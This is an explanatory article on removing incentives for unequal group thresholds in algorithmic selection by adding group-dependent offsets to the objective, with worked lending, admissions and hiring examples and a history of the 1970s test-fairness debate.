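# Adding group-dependent offsets to a decision objective: removing incentives for unequal thresholds, and what it costs

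## Why a decision objective can call for unequal thresholds

Universities, banks, employers and courts choose some people from a larger pool, and many now use statistical models to do it. The model predicts an outcome for each person, such as graduating or repaying a loan, and the institution picks the people with the best predictions. An institution that does this well may require more of one group than of another, for instance a higher test score from black applicants than from white applicants for the same place. This can happen without anyone intending it, because when the same test score goes with different results in different groups, getting the best total outcome means requiring different scores from them.

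One remedy is to have the institution optimise a different objective. Designers add an *offset*, a term that depends on group membership, to the original objective and choose its size to remove the reason for treating the groups differently. The idea goes back to a 1971 article on educational testing by Richard Darlington. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) develops a version for algorithmic decisions.

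### A lender with eighty loans

Take an invented lender with money for 80 loans and 160 applicants, half of them from group A and half from group B. Group membership is the *protected attribute*, written S: a characteristic such as race or sex that should not drive the decision. The only other thing the lender knows about an applicant is a credit score T, which can be 50, 60, 70 or 80. Each group has 20 applicants at each score. Past loans show how often such people repay:

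| Credit score | Group A repays | Group B repays |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 75% |
| 70 | 80% | 65% |
| 60 | 70% | 55% |
| 50 | 60% | 45% |

The lender's *objective*, or utility function, is the number of repaid loans, which it wants to make as large as possible. Its capacity limit is 80 loans. Its *selection policy* is the rule that turns an applicant's score and group into a yes or a no. A *threshold*, or cut-off, is the score at which the policy switches from no to yes.

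With a cut-off of 70 for everybody, the lender makes 40 loans to each group and expects 62 repayments. But the 20 people in group B who score 70 repay 65% of the time, while the 20 people in group A who score 60 repay 70% of the time. If the lender moves those 20 loans from group B to group A, it expects 63 repayments, only one more than before. Applicants from group A then need a score of 60, and applicants from group B need 80.

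The same swap works in general. Let Y be the outcome (1 if the person repays, 0 if not) and E[Y | S, T] its average among people of group S with score T. Whenever a selected person has a lower E[Y | S, T] than a rejected one, exchanging the two raises the expected total of Y. The lender can no longer improve the total this way only when E[Y | S, T] is above some common level c for everyone it selects and below c for everyone it rejects. With a capacity limit, c is the level at which the loans run out.

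Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reach the same rule without a capacity limit, for judges who decide whom to detain before trial. There Y marks a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. The value of a policy d that uses the information X is

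E[d(X) · (Pr(Y = 1 | X) − c)].

Each detained person adds the bracket to the total and each released person adds nothing, so the best policy detains exactly those for whom the bracket is positive. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe this as a single threshold that holds everyone to the same standard irrespective of race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives the same form of rule and warns that it will probably be unfair by the usual group measures.

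The threshold is uniform on the predicted outcome but not on the credit score. The two credit-score cut-offs coincide only if both groups reach the level c at the same T, and in the example group B reaches it at a T 15 points higher.

Groups can differ in this way even when they do equally well on average. *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole's report for the American College Testing Program, works through an example. The two groups had the same average and spread in both test scores and later performance, but the test predicted performance less well for the minority. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of high performance for minority applicants. Predictions for their high scorers were closer to the average, and a selective college that chose by predicted performance admitted very few of them.

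Economists would call the lender's behaviour statistical discrimination. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) define this as using a protected attribute to achieve an unprejudiced goal as well as possible, and give the example of car insurers who charge men more because men have more accidents. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which the decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. The lender gives up no profit, so telling it to optimise harder will not equalise its thresholds.

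### Deleting group membership from the inputs

Hiding S from the lender is an obvious response, and it works in the example as it stands. With only T, the lender sees repayment rates of 82.5%, 72.5%, 62.5% and 52.5%, and sets one cut-off at 70.

Real lenders, though, know more about applicants than a single score. Suppose the form also asks for an address, and that at every score nine in ten members of group A live north of the river and nine in ten members of group B live south of it. The address helps predict repayment only because it indicates group. Northerners with a score of 60 repay 68.5% of the time, while southerners with a score of 70 repay only 66.5% of the time, so the lender funds northerners who score at least 60 and southerners who score at least 80. Group A gets 56 loans and group B gets 24, compared with 40 each without the address, even though the lender never learns anyone's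 group. The lender's decisions are also cruder, because it now turns down group A applicants who score 70 but live in the south.

The mechanism is an identity about averages. If Z stands for everything else on the form, then

E[Y | T, Z] = Σₛ Pr(S = s | T, Z) · E[Y | S = s, T, Z].

A lender that cannot see S weights the two groups' outcomes by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group, given the form. The better the form predicts group membership, the closer the lender's decisions come to those it would make if it knew S. Deleting S removes an input but doesn't change the objective, so the lender still has the same incentive to infer S from the form.

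Such proxies are easy to find. Sharma (2026), writing from the American lender Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as an example in hiring, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a combination of features, such as a browsing history, can reveal what no single feature does. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which the protected attribute, future parental leave, could not have been an input because the employer cannot observe it. An employer whose goal depends on hours worked does better by avoiding people who will take leave, and it can guess who they are from the age and gender on the application.

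According to Sharma, lenders usually look for proxies next and remove those too, which lowers accuracy. Sharma proposes adjusting the proxies instead. A test flags a feature if some range of its values is too concentrated in one group, and a second model then adjusts the feature until the concentration falls. In Sharma's experiments, predictions were better with the adjusted feature than without the feature. But the method treats features one at a time, and it is designed only to stop each one from revealing more about group membership than the remaining data already do. A model that combines the remaining data can still infer group membership, and still benefits from doing so.

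Withholding S can also do harm even when it succeeds in keeping S from influencing decisions. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin, among other jurisdictions, adopted separate tools for this reason. Most people would call it fair to interpret the evidence differently by sex in this case. Whether an incentive to use S is objectionable therefore depends on the case and can't be settled by a rule about which inputs are allowed.

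### Adding an offset to the objective

An offset changes the objective rather than the inputs. Suppose S is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and each loan counts as Y + wS instead of Y, where w is a fixed number. The lender then maximises the expected total of Y + wS over the people it selects. By the same swapping argument, it ranks applicants by E[Y | S, T] + wS.

When the expected outcome rises in a straight line with the score, as it does here, the effect on the cut-offs is easy to write down. Let E[Y | S = s, T = t] = aₛ + bt. Then the two cut-offs are

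t₁ = (c − a₁ − w) / b for group A, and t₀ = (c − a₀) / b for group B,

and the gap between them is t₁ − t₀ = (a₀ − a₁ − w) / b. In the example a₁ is 0.10, a₀ is −0.05 and b is 0.01. Without an offset, group A's cut-off lies 15 points below group B's. Each 0.01 that the lender takes off w raises group A's cut-off by one point relative to group B's. Since the number of loans is fixed, c moves too: one group's cut-off goes up and the other's comes down.

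| Offset w | Lowest score funded, A | Lowest score funded, B | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 63 |
| −0.15 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 62 |
| −0.30 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 57 |

Because the scores come in steps of ten, any w between −0.05 and −0.25 would lead the lender to pick the same 80 people as in the middle row. But only −0.15 makes the two groups worth the same to the lender at every score. At that value, the lender also gains nothing from having the address on the form. A northerner with a given score is more likely to repay but also more likely to carry the deduction, and the two effects cancel exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues base their criterion, value-of-information fairness, on there being no gain from knowing S.

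The sign of the offset varies between papers. In a simulated college admissions problem, Jørgensen and colleagues code the majority as 1 and get w = −0.070, a deduction for the majority. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) value each applicant at E[Y(1) | X], where Y(1) records whether the applicant would graduate if admitted, and add λ for applicants from an underrepresented group. If the number of places is fixed, a deduction for one group and an equal bonus for the other produce the same ranking and so the same admissions. If it isn't fixed, the deduction reduces the total number selected and the bonus increases it.

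Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a result about decision makers who agree on how to rank people within each group and on who is worth admitting at all, and differ only in how much they value diversity. Any policy that cannot be improved for one of them without making it worse for another is a set of group-specific thresholds. Choosing an offset is thus one way to choose a pair of thresholds, but it requires the designer to state what the gap between them is worth.

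### Darlington and the test-fairness debate of the 1970s

Darlington proposed such a statement of worth during an earlier debate about fairness, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) reconstruct in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether the tests that colleges and employers used were discriminatory, and psychometricians tried to define the question mathematically.

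Anne Cleary gave the first formal answer. She called a test biased against or in favour of a group if a common prediction line gives consistently wrong predictions for its members. In a study of three colleges, she found little sign that the SAT, the American admissions test, was biased in this sense. Later and larger studies found that it overpredicted the college grades of black students. As in the lender's case, one group had a lower expected outcome at the same score. Avoiding bias in Cleary's sense then requires a separate prediction line for each group. A college that uses these lines and admits the applicants with the best predictions will require higher scores from black applicants. These unequal thresholds are fair by Cleary's definition and optimal under the unmodified objective.

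Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness lies in how an institution uses a test. He thought the ratio between the shares of two groups that qualify should equal the ratio between the shares that would succeed. Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. Computer scientists reinvented this condition in 2016 as equality of opportunity.

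Darlington's 1971 article put the rival criteria into a common form, as the correlation each requires between test scores and group membership. Suppose that group and later performance correlate at 0.2, the value he used for his graph, and that test and performance correlate at 0.5. Cleary's criterion then requires test and group to correlate at 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, which Cole's definition satisfies, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth requires zero. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated.

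Darlington did not pick a winner among the four. He argued that the balance between a test's validity (how well it predicts performance) and the representation of groups was a question of policy, and that whoever runs the selection should answer it openly. The answer takes the form of a number k. If a college regards a minority applicant who will perform at level Y as just as desirable as a majority applicant who will perform at Y + k, it should select on

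Y − kC,

where C is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. He called the result "culturally optimum" and avoided the word fair. In the notation used above, k is −w. With k = 0 the rule reduces to Cleary's.

Cole compared the definitions using the same hypothetical pool of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one of her cases, a single prediction line fits both groups, but the minority scores one standard deviation lower on the test.

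| Rule | Minority cut-off | Majority cut-off | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (k = 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington (k = 0.5) | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |

A k of 0.5 separates the cut-offs by one point because each point on this test predicts half a point of performance. Working backwards from the cut-offs gives a k of about 0.34 for Thorndike's rule and about 0.42 for Cole's. In this case, then, a rule stated as equality between groups implies a value of k, which the college would have had to write down under Darlington's formula.

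Cole thought that Darlington's model showed "a priori favoritism" and that a college focused on the value of selecting certain people might neglect the criterion and admit many who would fail. This is a real danger if k is large, but it applies to any rule that lowers a cut-off, including Cole's. In another of her cases, where the prediction lines also differ, her rule selects more minority applicants than Darlington's does with k = 0.5. The stronger objection is that Darlington's formula doesn't specify how large k should be.

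By 1976 others in the field had come to think that the definitions concealed value judgements. Robert Linn wrote that these values had to be made explicit, and Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen wanted to treat the whole problem as one of maximising expected utility. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the research then nearly stopped. Institutions had no clear grounds for choosing among the competing definitions, and Cole herself concluded in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

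Much of the newer literature also leaves the size of the offset to preference. Nilforoshan and colleagues, for example, call their λ an "arbitrary constant". Jørgensen and colleagues instead want to derive the size. In their approach, the designer first names the features that a decision may legitimately rest on, then uses the w at which knowing a person's group adds nothing to those features.

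## Deciding which incentive should be removed

An offset removes an incentive to treat two groups differently, so designers have to decide which incentives they object to. Jørgensen and colleagues approach this by considering how much a decision maker would gain from learning a person's group. The gain depends on what else the decision maker knows, and the hard choices are about what knowledge to assume.

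### The value of knowing a person's group

For any set of variables M, let V(M) be the highest expected utility that a policy can reach when it uses only the variables in M. The *value of information* of S relative to M is the increase that S would bring:

V(M ∪ {S}) − V(M).

It is never negative, because a policy can always ignore S. Ronald Howard introduced the concept to decision analysis in 1966.

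For the lender with 80 loans, the value of S relative to the credit score is one repayment. Deducting 0.15 for each loan to group A reduces this value to zero.

Jørgensen and colleagues turn this into a fairness property of the objective. They call the features on which a decision may legitimately rest *essential features*, written F. The objective satisfies *value-of-information fairness* if S has no value of information relative to F:

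V(F ∪ {S}) = V(F).

Because the property concerns decisions rather than predictions, a range of deductions satisfies it when the lender has exactly 80 loans, but only a deduction of 0.15 satisfies it for every number of loans.

The definition includes neither the policy in use nor the available inputs. These matter at the next step, when the institution maximises the fair objective with whatever inputs it has. Jørgensen and colleagues call the resulting policy fair only if every input it uses helps achieve that objective. Suppose a college knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and the groups are equally able. Admitting only one group would yield as much expected ability as a lottery, so without this condition it would count as fair.

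### Why the comparison uses essential features

Asking whether S adds anything to the policy's inputs gives the wrong answer when those inputs already reveal S. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school a person attends, and the school affects later grades. Once the university knows the school, learning the applicant's race adds nothing. Yet the best predictions still depend on race, because a person of another race might have gone to another school and received another prediction.

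If the university stops looking at the school, the predictions no longer depend on race, but race would now be worth knowing. The value of information relative to the actual inputs is therefore positive in this case, whereas it was zero when race influenced the predictions.

The opposite problem arises when the inputs are biased. If teachers mark one group down, a college needs to know an applicant's group to interpret the grade correctly. S then has value relative to the grade, and most people would want the college to use it.

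For these reasons, Jørgensen and colleagues allow F to contain features that nobody can observe at decision time, such as how well a doctor's future patients will recover. The designer imagines a decision maker who knows F and asks whether S would still be useful to it. Jørgensen and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for choosing F. First, a feature is essential if it would be legitimate to use even if it turned out to be strongly correlated with S. Second, the essential features should together be sufficient, so that someone who knew them all would have no legitimate use for S. Sometimes S is itself essential, as parental status is for child benefit, and then every objective passes this test.

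### Parental leave and working hours

In the parental leave example, the employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. Each person hired contributes Q · W, where Q is the quality of their work and W is the hours they work. S indicates whether they will take parental leave, which reduces W. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that hiring to maximise this objective probably conflicts with EU law, which prohibits treating workers less favourably for taking leave. They regard Q as the only essential feature.

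Suppose people who take leave work 1,000 hours in the year, everyone else works 1,600, and one person in five takes leave. Someone who satisfies 1.5 customers an hour but takes leave satisfies 1,500 in the year, while someone who satisfies only one an hour but doesn't take leave satisfies 1,600. If there are fewer jobs than applicants, an employer that already knew everyone's quality would still gain from knowing who will take leave.

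Jørgensen and colleagues propose replacing W, a person's hours, with W − E(W | S), their hours minus the average for people with the same leave status. With the numbers above, this removes too much, because everybody works exactly the average for their status and so has zero adjusted hours. The objective passes the fairness definition, as any constant objective does, but it is useless for hiring because it gives the employer no reason to prefer better workers. Their formula gives weight to quality only if better workers work longer or shorter hours than others with the same leave status.

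Adding the overall average back solves this. Each person hired then counts as

Q · (W − E(W | S) + E(W)).

The overall average is 1,480 hours, so the two applicants are worth 2,220 and 1,480, and the better worker ranks first. The employer still sees only the application when it hires, but age and gender now help only if they predict quality.

### Biased grades and hair length

A fair objective sometimes requires a policy that uses group membership. Suppose a college wants able students, and ability A has the same distribution in two groups, coded S = 1 and S = −1. The college sees each applicant's group and a grade G = A + αS, where αS is a bias in the marking. Jørgensen and colleagues treat ability as the essential feature. If the college knew everyone's ability, it would have no use for S, so the objective needs no offset. Because it sees grades instead of ability, it should subtract the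 bias and admit applicants for whom G − αS is at least zero, using a different grade cut-off for each group.

If α is half a standard deviation of ability, a single grade cut-off at zero admits 69% of the favoured group and 31% of the other. The corrected rule admits half of each group and raises the college's expected utility by 13%. Forbidding the college from using S would leave the bias in place.

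Knowing S isn't always enough to correct the data. In another of their examples, teachers give the strong students in one group the grades that weak students would get. A low grade in that group is then as likely to come from a strong student as from a weak one, and a policy that admits nobody from the group still counts as fair.

Grades can also be unbiased but less precise for one group. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a college that benefits only from students at least one standard deviation above average ability. If the random error in one group's grades has twice the variance of the other's, the best cut-offs are 3 for that group and 2 for the other. Even if the groups are equally able, these cut-offs admit about 4% of the first and 8% of the second. The college's objective satisfies value-of-information fairness, so this property does not guarantee equal thresholds or equal admission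 rates. They defend the policy by pointing out that it minimises the expected loss from wrong decisions within each group, and say the real remedy is to measure ability better in the group with less precise grades.

In the hair length example, an employer is hiring for heavy physical work and knows only the applicants' hair length. Group membership influences both strength and hair length, so hair length predicts strength. If strength is the essential feature, the fair policy is to hire everyone on one side of a hair-length cut-off. This seems wrong, partly because an applicant could change the decision by getting a haircut. Hiring at random would ignore a legitimate requirement of the job. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that any acceptable policy exists with these data and recommend collecting better information. They therefore regard value-of-information fairness as necessary but not sufficient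 for a fair policy.

### Reading the incentive from a causal diagram

Designers who know how the variables influence one another can sometimes check an objective without numbers. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, including the decision D and the utility U. They then replace the arrows into D with arrows from the essential features F, as if the decision maker knew only F. If F blocks every path between S and U, whichever way its arrows point, S has no value of information relative to F.

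The rules for blocking come from a standard concept called *d-separation*. Knowing F blocks a path such as S → F → U or S ← F → U. A path where two arrows meet at a variable, such as S → G ← A, is instead blocked until we learn G or anything that G affects.

In the parental leave example, the path S → W → U stays open when the employer knows only quality, so the objective may fail. If the objective depended on quality alone, the arrow from W to U would disappear and the objective would pass. More generally, an objective passes whenever it depends only on the essential features and the decision. In the biased grades example, the path is S → G ← A → U, and knowing ability blocks it. If the designer had named the grade as the essential feature instead, knowing it would have opened the path, because among students with the same grade, group membership gives information about ability.

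Passing this check is sufficient for value-of-information fairness but not necessary. An open path shows only that S would have value for some strengths of the influences in the diagram. In a particular case two influences may cancel, which is how offsets work. But an offset also makes U depend directly on S, and this adds an arrow that no essential feature can block, so an objective with an offset always fails the check, even when the offset is exactly the right size. A designer can therefore use the diagram to show that no offset is needed, but not to confirm that a given offset works.

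Jørgensen and colleagues took the criterion from research on the incentives of AI systems. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as having an *observation incentive* for a variable if observing it would raise the agent's maximum expected utility, which is the same as the variable having value of information. Earlier researchers had proved that there is no such incentive when every path is blocked. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that an open path always permits one. They add that an agent that cannot observe the variable may infer it from what it can observe.

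The 2019 paper also applied the idea to a well-known case at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other wants to covertly reduce the number of women. Both use the same input, and gender influences their decisions along the same causal path, but only the second may gain from knowing an applicant's gender. Jørgensen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that treats fairness as a property of the utility function, but this example comes close to doing so. Jørgensen and colleagues add the step of replacing the decision's actual inputs with essential features before applying the criterion.

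### Testing an objective with data

Most institutions don't have a reliable causal diagram, but they can estimate the value of information from records. Jørgensen and colleagues split the records into two halves. On one half, they fit the best policy that uses only F and the best policy that uses both F and S. They then compare the policies' average utilities on the other half, because an extra input almost always appears to help on the data used for fitting. If the policy with S does reliably better, the objective is not fair relative to F. In records of American defendants, they found that race had value once the seriousness of the charge was known.

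A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because the test can miss a modest value of information if the sample is small or the model is too simple to use S well. The test also requires records of the essential features, so it cannot be used when F is something like true ability.

### Counterfactual fairness and equalized odds

Most other definitions restrict the policy and leave the objective unchanged. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's chance of a favourable decision would have been the same if their protected attribute, S, had been different. Everitt and colleagues say that an objective creates a *response incentive* for S if, under every optimal policy, changing S would change the decision in some cases. They prove that an objective creates this incentive exactly when every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness.

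Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this definition is too weak in the parental leave example. Leave that someone takes next year can't affect an application they have already written. Changing S would therefore change no decision, so every hiring policy is counterfactually fair, even one that tries to guess who will take leave. The example has value of information even though it has no response incentive.

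They also argue that counterfactual fairness can be too strict. If the biased grades in the earlier example also contain random errors, a student's actual grade doesn't determine the grade they would have had in the other group, which could be anything. To be counterfactually fair, the college must give each student a chance of admission equal to the average over all the grades they might have had in the other group. For the students with the best chance of admission, that average can match their own chance only if all those grades give the same chance. The same reasoning then extends to every other student, so the college has to ignore grades and hold a lottery. Value-of-information fairness still permits the sensible rule of subtracting the bias and admitting those who score above zero.

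*Equalized odds* requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of selection in both groups. Jørgensen and colleagues argue against it with an example in which ability takes the place of the outcome and a college can see each applicant's ability. The college openly discriminates, gaining from every admission in one group and losing from every admission in the other. Both groups have the same average ability, but ability varies less in the favoured group. The college's best policy under equalized odds is to admit everyone whose ability lies within 1.18 of the average and reject everyone else, including the most able. This admits 76% of the favoured group and 59% of the other, so the college still discriminates even though it treats people of equal ability alike.

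The example shows that a constraint can still allow a lot of discrimination when the objective is discriminatory. The objective would fail value-of-information fairness at the start, since group membership is valuable even when ability is known. But value-of-information fairness has a similar gap. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital that preferred unqualified doctors would pass their test if qualifications were the essential feature. Both approaches need a sensible objective. The more general case against constraints rests on theorems showing that they usually require sacrificing several goals at once.

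### The case for one cut-off on the predicted outcome

The most serious objection to equalising thresholds on a test or credit score is that the institution was already treating people equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single threshold on predicted risk because it applies the same standard to everyone, and they would let the prediction use group membership where that makes it more accurate. Any offset that equalises thresholds on some other score will make the thresholds on predicted risk unequal.

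With a deduction of 0.15, the lender funds people in group B who repay 65% of the time and rejects people in group A who repay 70% of the time. A rejected applicant from group A could reasonably complain of being held to a higher standard.

The expanded 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper illustrates the argument with diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, people benefit from the test when their risk is at least 2%. A cut-off of 1.5%, which medical researchers have suggested, would mean screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans in a sample of about 15,000 American adults. Screening 75% of each group would require cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test that would benefit them, and some White Americans would have a test they would be better off without.

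A score based only on age and body mass index has a similar effect, because Asian patients have a higher risk of diabetes than White patients of the same age and body mass index. A single cut-off of 1.5% on that score corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Using equal thresholds on the simpler score harms people in both groups.

Diabetes screening is an especially favourable case for the argument, because there are enough tests for everyone. The common cut-off gives each patient the decision that is best for them without making anyone else worse off. When loans or college places are limited, as they usually are, a common cut-off maximises total repayments or graduations, but some of the people it rejects would have been accepted under another rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers may want to give priority to some groups when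 resources are limited. They make similar exceptions where the same decision harms one group more, or where it affects other people, as when a diverse class benefits all students.

The argument also requires good predictions of the right outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid black borrowers and so predicts default from ZIP codes alone. If black and white applicants within each ZIP code default equally often, the predictions are accurate on average for both groups, but the bank can still reject creditworthy black applicants because they live in riskier areas. And if police arrest black people more often than white people for the same drug offences, a single cut-off on the predicted risk of arrest holds black people to a stricter standard for the same behaviour.

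### What the choice of essential features decides

Jørgensen and colleagues respond to this position through the choice of F. In their simulated admissions problem, a university knows each applicant's group, test score and résumé score and wants to maximise the number of graduates. If graduation is the only essential feature, the original objective already satisfies value-of-information fairness, because it depends only on graduation. A single cut-off on the predicted outcome is therefore a special case of value-of-information fairness, and someone who agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel can adopt this criterion by putting the outcome in F.

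They choose the test score instead, because without résumé scores the university would require higher test scores from minority applicants, and they think many people would find this unfair. This argument appeals to intuition about a situation the university isn't in. With résumé scores available, minority applicants in the simulation are more likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test and résumé scores, so the university already favours them at equal scores. The offset increases this advantage, so that a majority applicant needs a predicted chance of graduation 7 percentage points higher than a minority applicant does.

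The choice of F determines even the direction of the offset:

| Essential features | More likely to graduate when these are equal | Offset that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation | Neither group | None |
| Test score | Majority | Deduction for the majority |
| Test score and résumé score | Minority | Deduction for the minority |

The offset in each row removes a real incentive to use group membership, and we cannot tell from the data which incentive is objectionable. On these figures, a university that considers résumés as legitimate as tests would have to penalise the minority. To avoid this, it would need a reason to treat the two scores differently, for example that résumés reflect unequal opportunities, though some people would say the same about tests.

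Jørgensen and colleagues openly treat moral intuitions about particular cases as the final test of a fairness definition, and they advise designers to reconsider F if the resulting policy seems unfair. In the hair length example, dropping strength from the essential features produces an offset that cancels the groups' difference in strength. Hair length then predicts nothing of value, so the employer has no reason to use it.

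This flexibility weakens one of their main claims, that they know of no intuitively fair policy their framework excludes. If designers can revise F whenever they dislike the result, such counterexamples will be hard to find. People may still find it easier to argue about whether a test score is a legitimate basis for admission than about whether Darlington's k should be 0.3 or 0.5, but they need to see what each list of essential features implies before choosing one.

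## Choosing the form of the offset and calculating its size

Once an institution has named its essential features, it can calculate the offset. A single number was enough for the lender with 80 loans because the gap between the groups was the same at every credit score. Usually the gap varies with the essential features, so a fully accurate offset must vary with it.

### The general formula

Let Y now be whatever the institution gains by selecting a person, not necessarily 0 or 1, and suppose it gains nothing from people it rejects. Jørgensen and colleagues work out offsets for particular cases, but one can also derive a general formula from their definition of value-of-information fairness. Replace Y with

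Ỹ = Y − (E[Y | F, S] − E[Y | F]).

The bracket is the amount by which learning a person's group changes what the institution expects from them, given their essential features F.

To see that Ỹ is fair, compare two decision makers. One knows both F and S, so the bracket is a known number for each person, and the expected value of selecting someone is

E[Ỹ | F, S] = E[Y | F, S] − E[Y | F, S] + E[Y | F] = E[Y | F].

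The other decision maker knows only F and has to average the bracket over the groups. Averaging E[Y | F, S] over the groups, weighted by how common each is among people with features F, gives E[Y | F], so the bracket averages to zero. This decision maker therefore also expects E[Y | F] from each person. Since the two rank applicants the same way, they do equally well however many places there are, and V(F ∪ {S}) = V(F). The averaging step uses the tower property, which *TowerDebias* (2024) also uses to reduce the influence of a protected attribute on predictions.

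With two groups, coded 1 and 0, the bracket simplifies to

g(F) · (S − Pr(S = 1 | F)),

where g(F) is the gap between the groups' expected outcomes among people with the same essential features. For the lender, the gap is 0.15 and each group makes up half the applicants at every score. The formula deducts 0.075 for a loan to group A and adds 0.075 for a loan to group B. With 80 loans to make, this has the same effect as deducting 0.15 for group A. But because the deductions and additions cancel out at each score, it avoids making loans as a whole look less valuable.

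The corrected objective for the parental leave example, Q · (W − E(W | S) + E(W)), is a special case. If quality, the essential feature, is unrelated to hours and to leave, the bracket equals Q · (E(W | S) − E(W)), which is the amount this objective subtracts from the original Q · W. If hours varied with quality differently in the two groups, the designer would need separate averages at each level of quality.

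The institution doesn't need to know F when it decides, but whoever calculates the offset has to know how Y depends on F and S.

### A constant offset when places are limited

Most proposals use a constant offset, wS. If the gap g is the same at every score, setting w = −g cancels it. If the gap varies, no constant can cancel it at every score, but this isn't necessary when the number of places is fixed.

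Suppose the only essential feature is a score T, and expected outcomes rise with T in both groups. Filling the places in order of T gives a common cut-off, t*. Knowing S is useless if an institution that knew it would choose this same cut-off for both groups. It will do so if borderline applicants from the two groups are worth the same:

E[Y | S = 1, T = t*] + w = E[Y | S = 0, T = t*], so w = −g(t*).

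In each group, people above t* are worth more than this and people below it are worth less, so the size of the gap at other scores doesn't affect who is selected. The designer only needs to find the score at which the places run out and measure the gap there. Jørgensen and colleagues found the −0.070 in their admissions simulation numerically, by varying w until knowing S no longer helped a university that already knew the test score.

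A second invented lender has applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 50 and 80 in both groups. In group A, the repayment rate rises steadily from 60% at the lowest score to 90% at the highest. In group B it rises from 40% to 85%, so the gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 5.

| Share of applicants funded | Common cut-off | A repays at cut-off | B repays at cut-off | Offset needed | Cut-offs for A and B if the offset stays at −0.125 |
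|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 75 | 85% | 77.5% | −0.075 | 77 and 73 |
| Half | 65 | 75% | 62.5% | −0.125 | 65 and 65 |
| Five in six | 55 | 65% | 47.5% | −0.175 | 53 and 57 |

An offset that is right for a lender funding half its applicants becomes too large if the budget shrinks, and group A then needs higher scores than group B. If the budget grows, the offset becomes too small. A change in the applicant pool can also make the offset the wrong size by moving the cut-off. Choosing different essential features changes which gap the designer has to measure.

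A common mistake is to set the offset to the average gap among the people selected. When the second lender funds everyone who scores at least 65, its borrowers from group A repay 82.5% of the time and those from group B 73.75%, a gap of 8.75 percentage points, compared with 12.5 at the cut-off. An offset of −0.0875 would therefore produce unequal cut-offs, 63.5 for group A and 66.5 for group B. Averages can even mislead about which group faces the lower threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which blue drivers face the lower threshold for a police search, even though police search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, which suggests the opposite.

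The difference between average and borderline cases also appears in real data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Black patients had 0.7 more chronic conditions than White patients on average (1.9 compared with 1.2). At the score where enrolment became automatic, the gap was 1.0 (4.8 compared with 3.8).

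If illness is the essential feature, the health system should not cancel this difference, because the extra conditions are a good reason to enrol more Black patients. The fault lay in the algorithm's objective, which was to predict the cost of care. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care. An offset would therefore have to add the missing cost for Black patients, measured among equally ill patients.

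If there is no limit on places, the common cut-off also depends on which group the constant applies to. Suppose the second lender funds anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, which means a score of 60 in group A and 70 in group B. Deducting 0.10 for group A raises its cut-off to 70, while adding 0.15 for group B lowers its cut-off to 60. The amounts differ because the gap between the groups' chances of repaying is smaller at a score of 70 than at 60. The general formula gives a common cut-off of 66.

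### When a constant is the wrong form

Designers can check whether a constant offset is suitable by plotting each group's average outcome against the essential score. A constant is suitable if the two lines are parallel. If they converge or cross, a constant corrects the gap only at the cut-off. Designers can also repeat the fairness test with different numbers of places, because an unsuitable constant passes only when the number of places is close to the one used to calculate it.

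The lines cross in Cole's example of a test that predicts performance less well for the minority. If the test score is the essential feature, a selective college needs a deduction for the majority, but a college that admits most applicants needs a deduction for the minority, because low-scoring minority applicants have better expected results than majority applicants with the same scores.

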